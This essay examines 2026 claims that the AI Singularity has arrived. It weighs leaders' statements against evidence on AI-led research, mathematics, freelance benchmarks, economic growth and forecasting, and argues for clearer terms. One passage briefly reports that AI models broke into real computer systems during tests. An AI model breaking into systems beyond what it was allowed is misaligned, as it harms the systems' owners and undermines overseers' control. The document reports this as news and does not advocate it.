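- **22 July.** Musk posted "We are in the Singularity". He repeated it about a week later, adding that AI was "already superhuman at many things", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).
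- **25 July.** Altman said on the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) confirms the date.
- **19 August.** The payments company Stripe (2026) told its investors "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity".
- **October.** Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said "The singularity is here" in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's annual meetings, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*.

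Journalists have muddled some of this. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, dates Hassabis's remark to 20 May and says Musk endorsed Altman's framing, although Musk's first July post came three days before the podcast. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports that Musk was replying to a post about recent AI advances. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, quotes Stripe as announcing that the world "had entered the singularity", which makes a company's decision to adopt a date sound more like a discovery.

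The July remarks came after AI models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Commentators disagreed about whether the break-ins showed that people were losing control.

Other leaders avoided or dismissed the word. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers "the AI exponential". Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said in March that AGI had effectively arrived, but he later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. Musk was inconsistent about the date. In January he said the world had already entered the Singularity, but by early February he was describing a social network for AI agents as its beginning, according to Ma's *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (2026).

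### What did Altman mean?

Altman's 2025 essay is more careful than his podcast remark about self-improvement. It describes scientists who say AI has made them two or three times as productive, and researchers who use AI to build better AI. Altman calls this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and says it isn't the same as an AI system rewriting its own code completely autonomously. The podcast remarks quoted in news reports included no such qualification, and ABC News took him to mean that AI had become able to improve itself.

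The contrast between the essay and the podcast remark is easy to overstate, because the essay also opens by declaring that the takeoff has started. But the essay, unlike the remark, names a mechanism, so a reader can ask how much AI research is done by AI. Altman had partly answered this in June 2026, when he said AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If that was still nearly two years away, "in the singularity" can hardly have meant full recursive self-improvement.

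The more charitable reading is that Altman meant the same gradual process as in his essay, where "the singularity happens bit by bit". The event horizon would then be a point of no return, as it was for Musk, and wouldn't stop anyone from seeing ahead. He writes that "most of the path in front of us is now lit", which is almost the reverse of Vinge's opaque wall. One of Altman's forecasts was that 2026 would probably bring systems able to find novel insights, and it did.

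But if progress is gradual, it is hard to say that anything began in 2026. Altman describes progress as one smooth exponential that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. An ability that doubles every year will be 1,024 times as great in ten years as it is today, and ten years ago it was 1/1,024 as great. This is true in every year, so the curve has no special point at which a singularity could start. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, draws this conclusion in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. He calls it "a very bad idea" to treat the feeling of being at a critical point as evidence, since people would have that feeling anywhere on an exponential.

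This objection doesn't apply to Stripe's claim, which is about a bend in the curve. The company says it "simply saw a large inflection in long-run trends", such as the rate at which people start firms. It means an upward bend, not an inflexion point in Sandberg's sense. *The silicon god delusion*, by ftav, criticizes vague notions stated with "axiomatic certainty". That is a little unfair to Stripe's letter, which calls the term "fuzzy" in the same sentence as its claim, but the date it gives is something like an axiom.

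Hassabis's version is the hardest to test. His speech sounds like a forecast because the image of foothills implies that the Singularity is still ahead. A few hours later he told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that on his interpretation the word "means the era that we're in". Under that definition, nobody could show that the Singularity has not begun.

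### The critics, and what they took from Vinge

Shivam reports what several researchers told Business Insider about Altman's claim. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said he didn't believe AI had reached the threshold and didn't think Altman believed it either, citing Altman's own date of March 2028. Yampolskiy said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems can't keep learning as they work. He compared using one to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

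Bostrom also compared the present to falling into a black hole. A traveler can cross the event horizon without noticing, so we might be unable to tell from the inside when we have crossed. If so, what we observe now can neither refute nor support Altman's claim, because everything would look the same either way.

Other critics wanted signs of independent purpose. Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto said that AI systems "do not want anything". Brian Jackson, a research director at the consulting firm Info-Tech, said that in a real singularity, AI would set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. Good's argument doesn't require either. If a machine designed a better machine because its owners told it to, and its successor did the same, they would start an intelligence explosion without wanting anything. Among the people Shivam quotes from Business Insider, only the author James Barrat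 agreed with Altman, arguing that AI had already "slipped from our control".

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), say the term has "a precise meaning", which they attribute to Vinge in 1993: machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins to improve itself, causing an acceleration too fast for people to predict or control. They conclude that today's AI meets neither of the two main conditions, because it is not recursive and does not exceed human intelligence.

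This is a reasonable composite of Vinge's paper, but it makes the paper sound more precise than it is. Not all of Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence involve machines, and he never settled whether the Singularity was essentially that intelligence or the runaway change associated with it. He does describe both the loss of control and the failure of our models of the world.

On recursion, Riemer and Peter point out that a model can't make itself smarter while it runs, because its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are fixed once training ends. But Vinge didn't require a system to improve itself while running. He wrote of progress that creates "still more intelligent entities", and a model with fixed weights could help to create one by doing the research for its successor. Riemer and Peter's stronger argument is that people still start every round of improvement. However,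 a person might one day start the process with a single instruction and contribute nothing else, so a better test would be how much human work each round requires.

Other writers' versions of Vinge also differ from his text:

- Kahn has Vinge expecting "technological entities" of greater than human intelligence. Vinge's phrase was the creation "by technology of entities", which can include enhanced humans.
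- Clark, as Kahn reports, quoted Vinge as defining the Singularity as the moment AI speeds up science to a pace people struggle to match. Vinge did expect much faster progress, but as a result of superhuman intelligence. Rapid progress without superhuman minds, which is close to Clark's definition, was not the Singularity for him.
- Shivam's summary is closer. It has Vinge describing a point past which the future is unpredictable because whatever shapes it is no longer human. But Shivam also credits Good with describing the "singularity" in 1965, when Good wrote only of an intelligence explosion.

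Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science that Musk, OpenAI and Anthropic are "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat". He accepts that a time when AI improves mainly through its own coding and optimization is "slowly arriving", but adds that people have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint. Flint axes did none of the work of designing axes, so whether the comparison holds depends on how much AI now contributes to designing AI.

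### How much of the work of improving AI does AI do?

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised the work. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so it could be well off, but measurement error alone probably doesn't explain such a large rise.

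Claude leading a quarter of the work doesn't imply runaway acceleration. If that 26 percent now took no time and the remaining 74 percent took as long as before, the whole job would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because the work it leads still takes time and computing power.

People had kept mostly the work that required judgment. Axios reported in August that people still chose research goals, checked results and ran the computing infrastructure. On one safety-research problem that Shivam describes, Claude agents closed 97 percent of the available performance gap, while two human researchers working for about a week closed 23 percent. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. Anthropic said that large gaps remained in the model's judgment about which goals to pursue.

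Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of that judgment, the choice of experiments, in *TasteVal*. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently. Models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, they would have matched the best human attempts less than four months before reaching Opus 5.5's score.

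I think this result is stronger evidence than any count of lines of code. Thorstad's bottleneck objection applies especially to experiments, because an AI that writes code instantly still has to wait for a test to run. A researcher who needs only 43 percent of the computing power to get the same result has eased that bottleneck. But eight is a small number of tasks, and people had again decided what the experiments were for.

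A runaway also needs each round to help the next one enough. Release dates are weak evidence of this, because companies decide partly for marketing reasons what to call a new model. According to Forbes figures that Shivam cites, Anthropic took 444 days to get from one leading model to the next, then 186 days, then 73. Each gap was about 0.4 times the one before. If that ratio had continued, the next gap would have been about 29 days, and infinitely many models would have fitted into about two years. But the gaps in 2026 have averaged about 60 days, which looks more like Ord's case, in which cycles shorten until they reach a minimum length.

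METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete at least half the time, based on how long the tasks take humans. That length rose from about four minutes for a model released in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours by early 2026, a 180-fold increase that works out to one doubling about every three months. Two endpoints can't show whether the doublings were getting faster. They are compatible with a constant doubling time, which would continue whether or not AI was contributing much to AI research.

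So "larval" was a fair description in 2025 but would be too modest now. AI does a substantial part of the research that improves it, and in one test it chose experiments better than experts did. Nobody has shown that the process can run without people, or that each gain leads to a larger one. This fits Clark's own forecast in May that AI might be able to develop its own successors by the end of 2028, reported in TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026). His claim in October that the Singularity was here is consistent with that forecast only because he was talking about the pace of science.

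### Superhuman at mathematics, below par at freelance work

The mathematics of autumn 2026 is the best evidence that machines have passed people at something difficult. Kahn reports that in October OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, addressing more than 370 open problems. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*, from the same month, describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, no practical algorithm can improve even slightly on the standard approximations. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns waves and had been open since 1991.

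No human mathematician has ever produced so much across so many fields in so short a time. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or advanced roughly one in eleven. That is an extraordinary rate for open research problems, though most remain unsolved.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests something more ordinary, which is how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5 percent of them. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. That is very fast progress for thirteen months, but the best agent still fell short of a professional on nearly three projects in five.

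OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was tested on both mathematics and freelance work, so the contrast doesn't depend on comparing different models. QbitAI reported in September that it had scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. In Anthropic's comparison, it scored about 21 percent on the freelance projects. A model that fails to match one competent professional on about four in five projects isn't a superintelligence, even if it excels at mathematics.

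Riemer and Peter would say that the comparison was misguided, because there is "no single ladder" that people and machines are climbing. The uneven scores support their view. But one can count the fields in which machines do better without placing every mind on one scale, and if machines someday do better in nearly all of them, the lack of a single scale won't matter much. In the summer, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, called the idea that AI had passed this point "laughable". That word is too strong after the autumn's proofs, but he is still right that AI hasn't passed it.

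Clark's looser definition fits the evidence better. Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or years to work through OpenAI's proofs, so in pure mathematics AI has already set a pace that people struggle to match. Other sciences have to wait for experiments. In a survey by Codreanu and colleagues in September 2026, scientists in the United States and Britain said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. In a forty-hour week, that would make them about 1.2 times as productive, well below the two or three times that Altman had heard about. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

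### The economy has hardly noticed

The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1 percent in 2026, with investment in AI cushioning the effects of war in the Middle East, according to ABC Color's *Anthropic aboga por compartir mecanismos de seguridad a falta de regulación común* (2026). The fund's head, Kristalina Georgieva, said that AI could add up to half a percentage point a year "if done well". Even with that boost, growth would be far below Davidson's threshold of 30 percent a year.

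Even the scenario that Clark presented as extreme falls short. Anthropic's economists modeled a "singularity-esque" case in which American output rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. That is 43 percent over four years, or a little over 9 percent a year, and less if the figures include inflation. This would be by far the fastest growth in the modern history of a rich economy of that size, but output would still take about eight years to double.

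Individual companies can grow much faster than the world economy. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* estimated that Anthropic's revenue was growing at an annualized 8,400 percent. By the third quarter, according to ABC Color, revenue was rising 45 percent in three months, to $16.8 billion, which is about 340 percent annualized. That is still explosive growth, but the drop shows how quickly such a rate can fall. Four quarters at that level would total about $67 billion, less than 0.1 percent of a world economy that Stripe puts at somewhat over $100 trillion.

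Kahn reports that new sign-ups to Stripe rose 50 percent in a year, and that its median 2026 customer was earning 50 percent more than the median 2025 customer had at the same stage. A separate analysis of American census data found 20 percent more one-person firms since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat. These are real changes, and Stripe has a case if a bend in several trends is enough for a singularity. But a new firm may not add much to output, and Stripe acknowledges that innovative businesses are more likely to choose it, so its customers aren't typical of the economy.

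AI could be advancing in the laboratories even while output grows slowly. As Axios notes, companies have to redesign their work and governments have to gain expertise before fast progress in AI changes daily life. The figures rule out an economic explosion in 2026, but they don't show whether one is coming.

### Were the forecasts wrong, or only low?

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and the general public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies reached $100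 billion in July. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of the year, but they reached 94 percent by September.

Stripe told its investors that the world was "becoming harder to predict" and that events had already refuted many predictions by wise people. Those failures may be a sign that the prediction horizon is closing in. But forecasts can also fail because forecasters err in the same direction every time, and only that kind of failure is easy to correct.

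Suppose a forecaster says that three quantities will grow by factors of 2, 3 and 5, and they grow by 4, 6 and 10. Every forecast was too low by a factor of two, so anyone who had noticed the pattern could have corrected them exactly by doubling them. If the quantities instead grow by factors of 1, 48 and 5, the forecasts are still too low by a factor of two on (geometric) average, but doubling them makes two of the three worse. The forecaster was biased in the first case, while in the second the quantities were hard to predict, at least with the method used.

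Todd's results look mostly like the first case. The misses ran largely in one direction, and company leaders came fairly close, so some people had enough information to forecast decently. The FrontierMath miss is also smaller when measured in time. Benchmark scores tend to rise steeply in the middle of the range, so a forecaster who expects progress several months too late can be wrong by sixty points.

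There are two reasons for caution. First, all these questions depended on how fast AI would improve, so one surprise about that would push nearly every answer the same way. Dozens of misses may therefore amount to little more than one observation, which can't establish a stable bias. Second, company leaders may have done well because they are always optimistic and AI happened to improve quickly during this period. Musk predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 when it hadn't, according to Electrek.

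The experts' changes of mind are also hard to explain by a constant bias. According to 80,000 Hours, many had longer timelines to AGI in 2025 than a year earlier, then shortened them again within months. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. People who lengthened their timelines just before a burst of progress were adjusting in the wrong direction, and a simple rule such as "expect twice as much" wouldn't have corrected that.

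A fair test would apply a correction to forecasts for 2027 now, before the results are in, and then check whether the corrected forecasts beat the originals. Todd's findings show that forecasters underestimated AI, but without such a test they don't show much about whether the forecasters could have done better. The findings also cover only forecasts about AI, whereas Vinge claimed that our models in general would fail. Nobody has shown that forecasts of elections, births or house prices have become worse since 2025.

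### The signs Vinge told people to look for

Vinge's 1993 paper lists some symptoms that should appear as the Singularity approaches. Automation would take over increasingly high-level work, until the predicted "true technological unemployment" finally arrived. Ideas would spread faster, and even the most radical would soon become commonplace. In 1998 he added biological methods of building software to the list.

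The evidence on unemployment is thin so far. ABC News reported in July that companies in industries from technology to airlines had attributed thousands of job cuts to AI. That is few in an economy with well over 100 million workers, and companies have reasons to blame a fashionable technology for cuts they wanted to make anyway. Marcus points to employers who boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehire people. The boom in one-person firms is ambiguous, since some founders may be taking an opportunity and others may have lost their jobs. A few months of announcements also can't establish the lasting unemployment that Vinge meant.

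Automation has clearly moved up to higher-level work, if proving famous conjectures counts. The software symptom has arguably appeared as well. Engineers train a large AI model on data and then study what it can do, rather than writing it line by line. But that was already true years before anyone declared the Singularity, so it is weak evidence that the Singularity had begun by 2026.

The symptom about radical ideas fits best. Altman wrote in 2025 that wonders "become routine, and then table stakes", and by the following summer a payments company had given a date for the Singularity in a letter about an acquisition. Vinge had predicted that in the years before the Singularity, it would loom larger over human affairs "till the notion becomes a commonplace".

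## Should the word be kept, defined more narrowly, or dropped?

AI company leaders announced the Singularity in 2026 without defining it, and as far as Gary Marcus knew, nobody but him had asked them to. He was slightly unfair to Demis Hassabis, who did explain what he meant, though "the era that we're in" is too vague to be a definition. Because the word has no single accepted meaning, Marcus had to check several claims in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*: that technology had grown beyond human control, that people had merged with AI through links to their brains, that the future had become impossible to foresee, and that machines had far surpassed any human. He concluded that none of these had happened.

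### A trilemma for believers

Eliminativism about the Singularity is the view that people should abandon the concept altogether. A philosophical argument for it from 2023 is aimed at people who hold that a technological singularity is likely to happen soon, and that we should act deliberately to make it go well or at least do no harm. Both claims depend on the concept, which must be literal, metaphorical or nonsensical. The eliminativist finds something wrong with each option:

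1. If "singularity" has its literal, mathematical sense, it is an artifact of equations and probably never occurs in nature.
2. If it is a metaphor for some radical change brought about by technology, the data don't show that the change is coming.
3. If it is nonsense, both claims are meaningless.

One of the eliminativist's examples of a literal singularity is water going down a drain. A rough formula for the water's speed is s = c/r, where r is the distance from the center and c depends on how fast the water was turning before someone pulled the plug. If the water moves at 1 centimeter per second when it is 10 centimeters from the center, it moves at 10 centimeters per second when it is 1 centimeter away. At the center, the formula gives an infinite speed. No water moves infinitely fast, so the formula must stop applying somewhere.

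David Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinite intelligence, but thinks machines could still rise far beyond human levels in a short time. The eliminativist replies that he can't give up the infinity and keep the word, because without the infinity "singularity" is only a metaphor. This is right about the word, but it matters little. Water going down a drain never reaches infinite speed, but it does speed up near the center. Likewise, a literal singularity may be impossible while something alarmingly close to it is still possible.

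The division into literal and metaphorical senses also leaves out one kind of growth. The eliminativist associates the literal sense with growth that reaches infinity on a specific date, and the metaphorical sense with exponential growth. Toby Ord's paper for Forethought describes growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite, which fits neither sense.

### Is the metaphor unsupported, or only the forecast?

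Most believers would choose the metaphor. The eliminativist thinks they rely mainly on an argument from acceleration. On this argument, technology has long been speeding up and will probably continue to for several decades, and if it does, it will transform our bodies, minds and societies. The objection is that the same data fit a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off.

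Suppose two quantities start at 1. One doubles every year, while the other grows almost as fast at first but levels off at 1,000. They reach 32 and 31 after five years, 1,024 and 506 after ten, and 32,768 and 970 after fifteen. Someone with five years of slightly inaccurate data couldn't tell which quantity they were measuring.

The eliminativist also uses Kurzweil's own chart as evidence against him. It shows the shrinking intervals between major steps in evolution and technology, and the best-fitting equation reaches infinity in 2029, although Kurzweil says that growth will stay finite. The curve for a similar series by the physicist Alexander Panov reaches infinity in 2027. Andrey Korotayev, who reanalyzed such curves, interprets these dates as inflection points, after which the pace of change should start to slow.

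The eliminativist anticipates several replies:

- Nobody can predict innovation, so a breakthrough might keep the exponential going. The eliminativist answers that in that case nobody has grounds for saying that the Singularity will come soon. This seems right.
- Forecasts based on logistic curves have often been wrong. The eliminativist blames the data or the forecasters' choices, and not the law of logistic growth. This answer is weak, since a believer in exponential growth could excuse any failed forecast in the same way.
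- Believers could defend the Singularity without the argument from acceleration. The eliminativist finds it hard to imagine an equally influential alternative. But I. J. Good gave one in 1965, and it doesn't depend on any curve.
- Believers could widen the metaphor. Robin Hanson has used "singularity" for any overwhelming departure from earlier trends, including the beginnings of farming and industry. The eliminativist compares him to Humpty Dumpty, who tells Alice that by "glory" he means "a nice knockdown argument".

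The comparison with Humpty Dumpty is unfair, because Hanson says what he means before using the word. But the more broadly the metaphor is applied, the less we can learn from it about the future. *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a half-serious blog post, argues that the Singularity was the industrial revolution and was over by the end of 1918. The post says this period met the criteria of unpredictable exponential growth in technology and a disorienting transformation of human life, and on a loose enough definition it is hard to say what is wrong with the argument.

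The larger problem with the second option is that it counts against a forecast, not a concept. If the data didn't support a forecast that bread will double in price by March, nobody would conclude that we should stop talking about prices. It is also a limited objection to the forecast, because if the data fit both curves, they don't show that growth will level off either.

The third option, abandoning the concept, is the least developed. The eliminativist cites critics who call the Singularity baloney or "the rapture of the nerds", and argues that claims about it are unfalsifiable. That complaint is reasonable when the word is left undefined, but it doesn't apply to someone who predicts that machines will take over nearly all AI research by a certain year and calls that the Singularity. The eliminativist also concedes that, without the concept, people might still build machines of superhuman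 intelligence and could still plan for the effects of AI. Abandoning it would therefore not resolve the most important questions.

### What makes this metaphor worse than others?

Many scientific terms began as metaphors. Physicists borrowed "current" from flowing water and then defined electric current as the amount of charge passing a point each second, so anyone misled by the metaphor could look up the definition. "Big Bang" wrongly suggests an explosion at some place in space, but cosmologists can correct that impression with their equations.

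Nothing comparable corrects the impressions that "singularity" gives. One reader pictures a graph going to infinity, another a horizon, and a third a break in history, and each can find a respectable author who meant roughly that. Unlike "current", the word was already a technical term when writers on technology borrowed it, so it suggests mathematics behind the claim even when there isn't any.

Another problem with the word, which Ramez Naam raised in his debate with George Dvorsky, is that people treat the Singularity as the solution to everything, including poor health, climate change and poverty. In the same debate, Dvorsky said he wanted to retire the word because it describes what we don't know instead of what we do know. He suggested replacing it with "Machine Intelligence Explosion". That is also a metaphor, but Good described the process it stands for, so critics have something specific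 to challenge.

### What researchers did in practice

In their 2011 draft, Salamon and Muehlhauser noted that "technological singularity" had come to mean many things and said they would discuss only the intelligence explosion, which they still called the singularity. One reader suggested changing "is" to "would be" in their sentence "the singularity is of great practical interest", because "is" treats the event as real before anyone has argued for it. The same objection applies to most sentences that begin with "the Singularity".

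Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, went further and dropped the word because people had used it in many different senses and it had acquired "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of these senses and connotations were irrelevant to his argument, which was about an intelligence explosion and especially machine superintelligence. He added that his argument didn't need to rely on fitting curves to past economic growth, so the eliminativist's second option hardly affects it.

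AISafety.info, a website that introduces readers to the risks of AI, describes "Singularity" as inconsistently used and "no longer in much use" in the AI alignment community, the people who work on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. It treats "intelligence explosion" and "hard takeoff" as separate terms.

The Singularity Institute agreed to become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013 to avoid confusion with Singularity University, which had just acquired the Singularity Summit (MIRI, 2013), so the new name was not a sign of this decline. The decline has also been limited. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) charted which terms later publications took over from earlier ones. Most were never reused, but "singularity" was among the few that had become shared vocabulary. Company leaders then took up the word, and if specialists drop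 it, other people can go on using it without the specialists' distinctions.

### Does a four-part definition help?

David Wood wants to keep the word because he thinks the Singularity could be the most important concept in human history. He also thinks loose talk by enthusiasts gives critics an excuse to dismiss the whole subject, so in Transpolitica he proposes a definition with four conditions: a radical break in history, superhuman AI as its cause, a transition of perhaps a decade at most, and an unforeseeable outcome.

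Wood says Singularity University uses "singularity" for the disruption that occurs when a technology such as digital photography overtakes an older one, but he thinks the full concept goes far beyond that. He also rejects defining the Singularity as the moment when an AI becomes self-aware, because the dangers and benefits come from what an AI can do, whether or not it has feelings.

A single name can be useful. "Intelligence explosion" describes a process, and people sometimes want a word for the whole event or for the time after it. Wood's definition also makes his commitments clear, so a critic can examine its four parts one at a time.

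But joining the parts makes the claim less likely to be true, which is easy to overlook once they share a name. Suppose someone thinks superhuman AI has a 70 percent chance of arriving this century. Suppose they also give a 70 percent chance to each of the three later parts, provided the earlier ones hold: that a radical discontinuity follows, that it happens within a decade, and that nobody can foresee the outcome. The chance of a Singularity in Wood's sense is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent, so a speaker who has argued well for superhuman AI still has to argue for the other three parts.

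The definition can also distract from the reasons for concern. If superhuman AI took forty years to transform the world, there would be no Singularity in Wood's sense, but his main worry, that humans would no longer be in control, could be just as serious.

Wood himself doesn't keep to the four parts. Transpolitica's *The Singularity Shadow* criticizes "singularity term overloading", the use of one term for several conflicting ideas, and recommends keeping to a core concept, the emergence of entities much more intelligent than present-day humans. Transpolitica's *The Singularity Principles* defines the Singularity as the emergence of artificial superintelligence, which Wood expects to follow soon after AGI. Transpolitica's *Denying the Singularity* describes AGI itself as "also known as the Technological Singularity". An AI that could do every job as well as a person, but no better, would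 be the Singularity only under the last of these definitions.

This looks like ordinary loose usage rather than an attempt to mislead. But Wood has thought about the problem more carefully than most people who use the word. If he can't keep its meaning consistent across one project, a stricter definition probably won't get everyone else to use it consistently.

### Are the replacements any clearer?

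Each of the usual replacements has at least two senses of its own.

Marcus uses AGI to mean AI that is at least as good as the best human. He lists ten things such a system should be able to do, and he counts at most two that current AI can do. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in March 2026 that AGI had effectively arrived. They may disagree about what current AI can do, but they are probably also using different thresholds. Many people might call a system AGI if it was as good as an average lawyer, nurse and programmer, but Marcus would not.

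The term "transformative AI" relies on a comparison to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which can imply very different growth rates. Researchers often use a threshold of 30 percent growth a year. Bostrom makes the same comparison, without using the term, and gets a much higher figure. He cites Hanson's estimates that the economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies, and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. Another jump of similar size would make it double about every two weeks, roughly 70 times as fast as at 30 percent growth. The term is also ambiguous about timing. A forecast of transformative AI by 2035 could mean that the technology will exist by then, or that it will already have transformed society. Steam engines were pumping water out of mines in the early eighteenth century, long before steam changed how most people lived.

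The term "recursive self-improvement" has caused the most trouble recently. Lermen writes in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* that Yudkowsky used it in 2008 to mean an AI rewriting the algorithm it runs on. OpenAI gives recursive self-improvement as its goal, but seems to mean AI systems doing AI research. An AI that rewrites itself might change within minutes, but if AI systems have to train a successor, people have some time to test it before using it. Two researchers writing for METR (2026) say such differences have caused "a lot of confusion". Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) found a similar problem in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers. Terms such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" covered everything from systems that revise their own answers to systems that conduct research, with very different amounts of human involvement.

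A "slow takeoff" can be slow in two ways. For the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, it means that AI changes the world substantially before it reaches its most powerful form. Growth can still become extremely fast, and AISafety.info reports that Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is "very likely". *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* explains that Hanson's version is mainly about progress being spread across many projects, and *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* lists it as probably not including an intelligence explosion. Sam Altman's 2025 announcement that "the takeoff has started" therefore also needed further explanation.

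New terms can also acquire the sort of aura that Bostrom disliked in "the Singularity." *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who saw both sincere belief and "some marketing" in the talk about recursive self-improvement. It also quotes an analyst who noticed that startups following the trend were raising huge sums.

The replacements are still an improvement, because the disagreements about them are narrower. The METR researchers note that everyone takes recursive self-improvement to involve some kind of feedback, and an extra phrase such as "by automating AI research" removes most of the remaining doubt. Davidson and colleagues similarly clarified "intelligence explosion" by dividing it into three types. By contrast, people can disagree about whether "the Singularity" refers to machines, the speed of technology or the limits of our foresight. It makes sense to keep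 the word when discussing the idea's history or quoting people who use it, but in an argument or a forecast it is better to drop it and state the specific claim.

### Four questions to ask

Since people will go on using the word, it helps to have some questions to put to any claim about the Singularity:

1. Which event is supposed to happen?
2. What threshold has to be crossed for it to count?
3. By when?
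4. What would count against the claim?

Vernor Vinge's 1993 paper begins, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." Vinge is forecasting only that people will have the means to create it by then, not that they will have done so.

The threshold is less clear. Vinge doesn't say how far above human level an intelligence must be. "Technological means" could refer to a method someone could use right away, or to techniques that later turn out to have been enough.

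The date is clear. Vinge presented the paper in March 1993, so the thirty years ended in March 2023.

Whether Vinge's forecast was wrong depends on how "means" is defined. If it refers to a usable method, the forecast was wrong, because as far as anyone knows, nobody could have built a superhuman intelligence in March 2023. If it refers to sufficient techniques, the forecast is still open, because if someone builds a superintelligence in 2035 with methods that researchers already had in 2023, a defender could say that Vinge was right.

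Vinge next wrote that the human era will end "shortly after", which is harder to test because it gives no date or threshold. But he also wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. This is a better forecast to hold him to because it is about the event itself. If no such intelligence exists at the end of 2030, his expectation will have been wrong.
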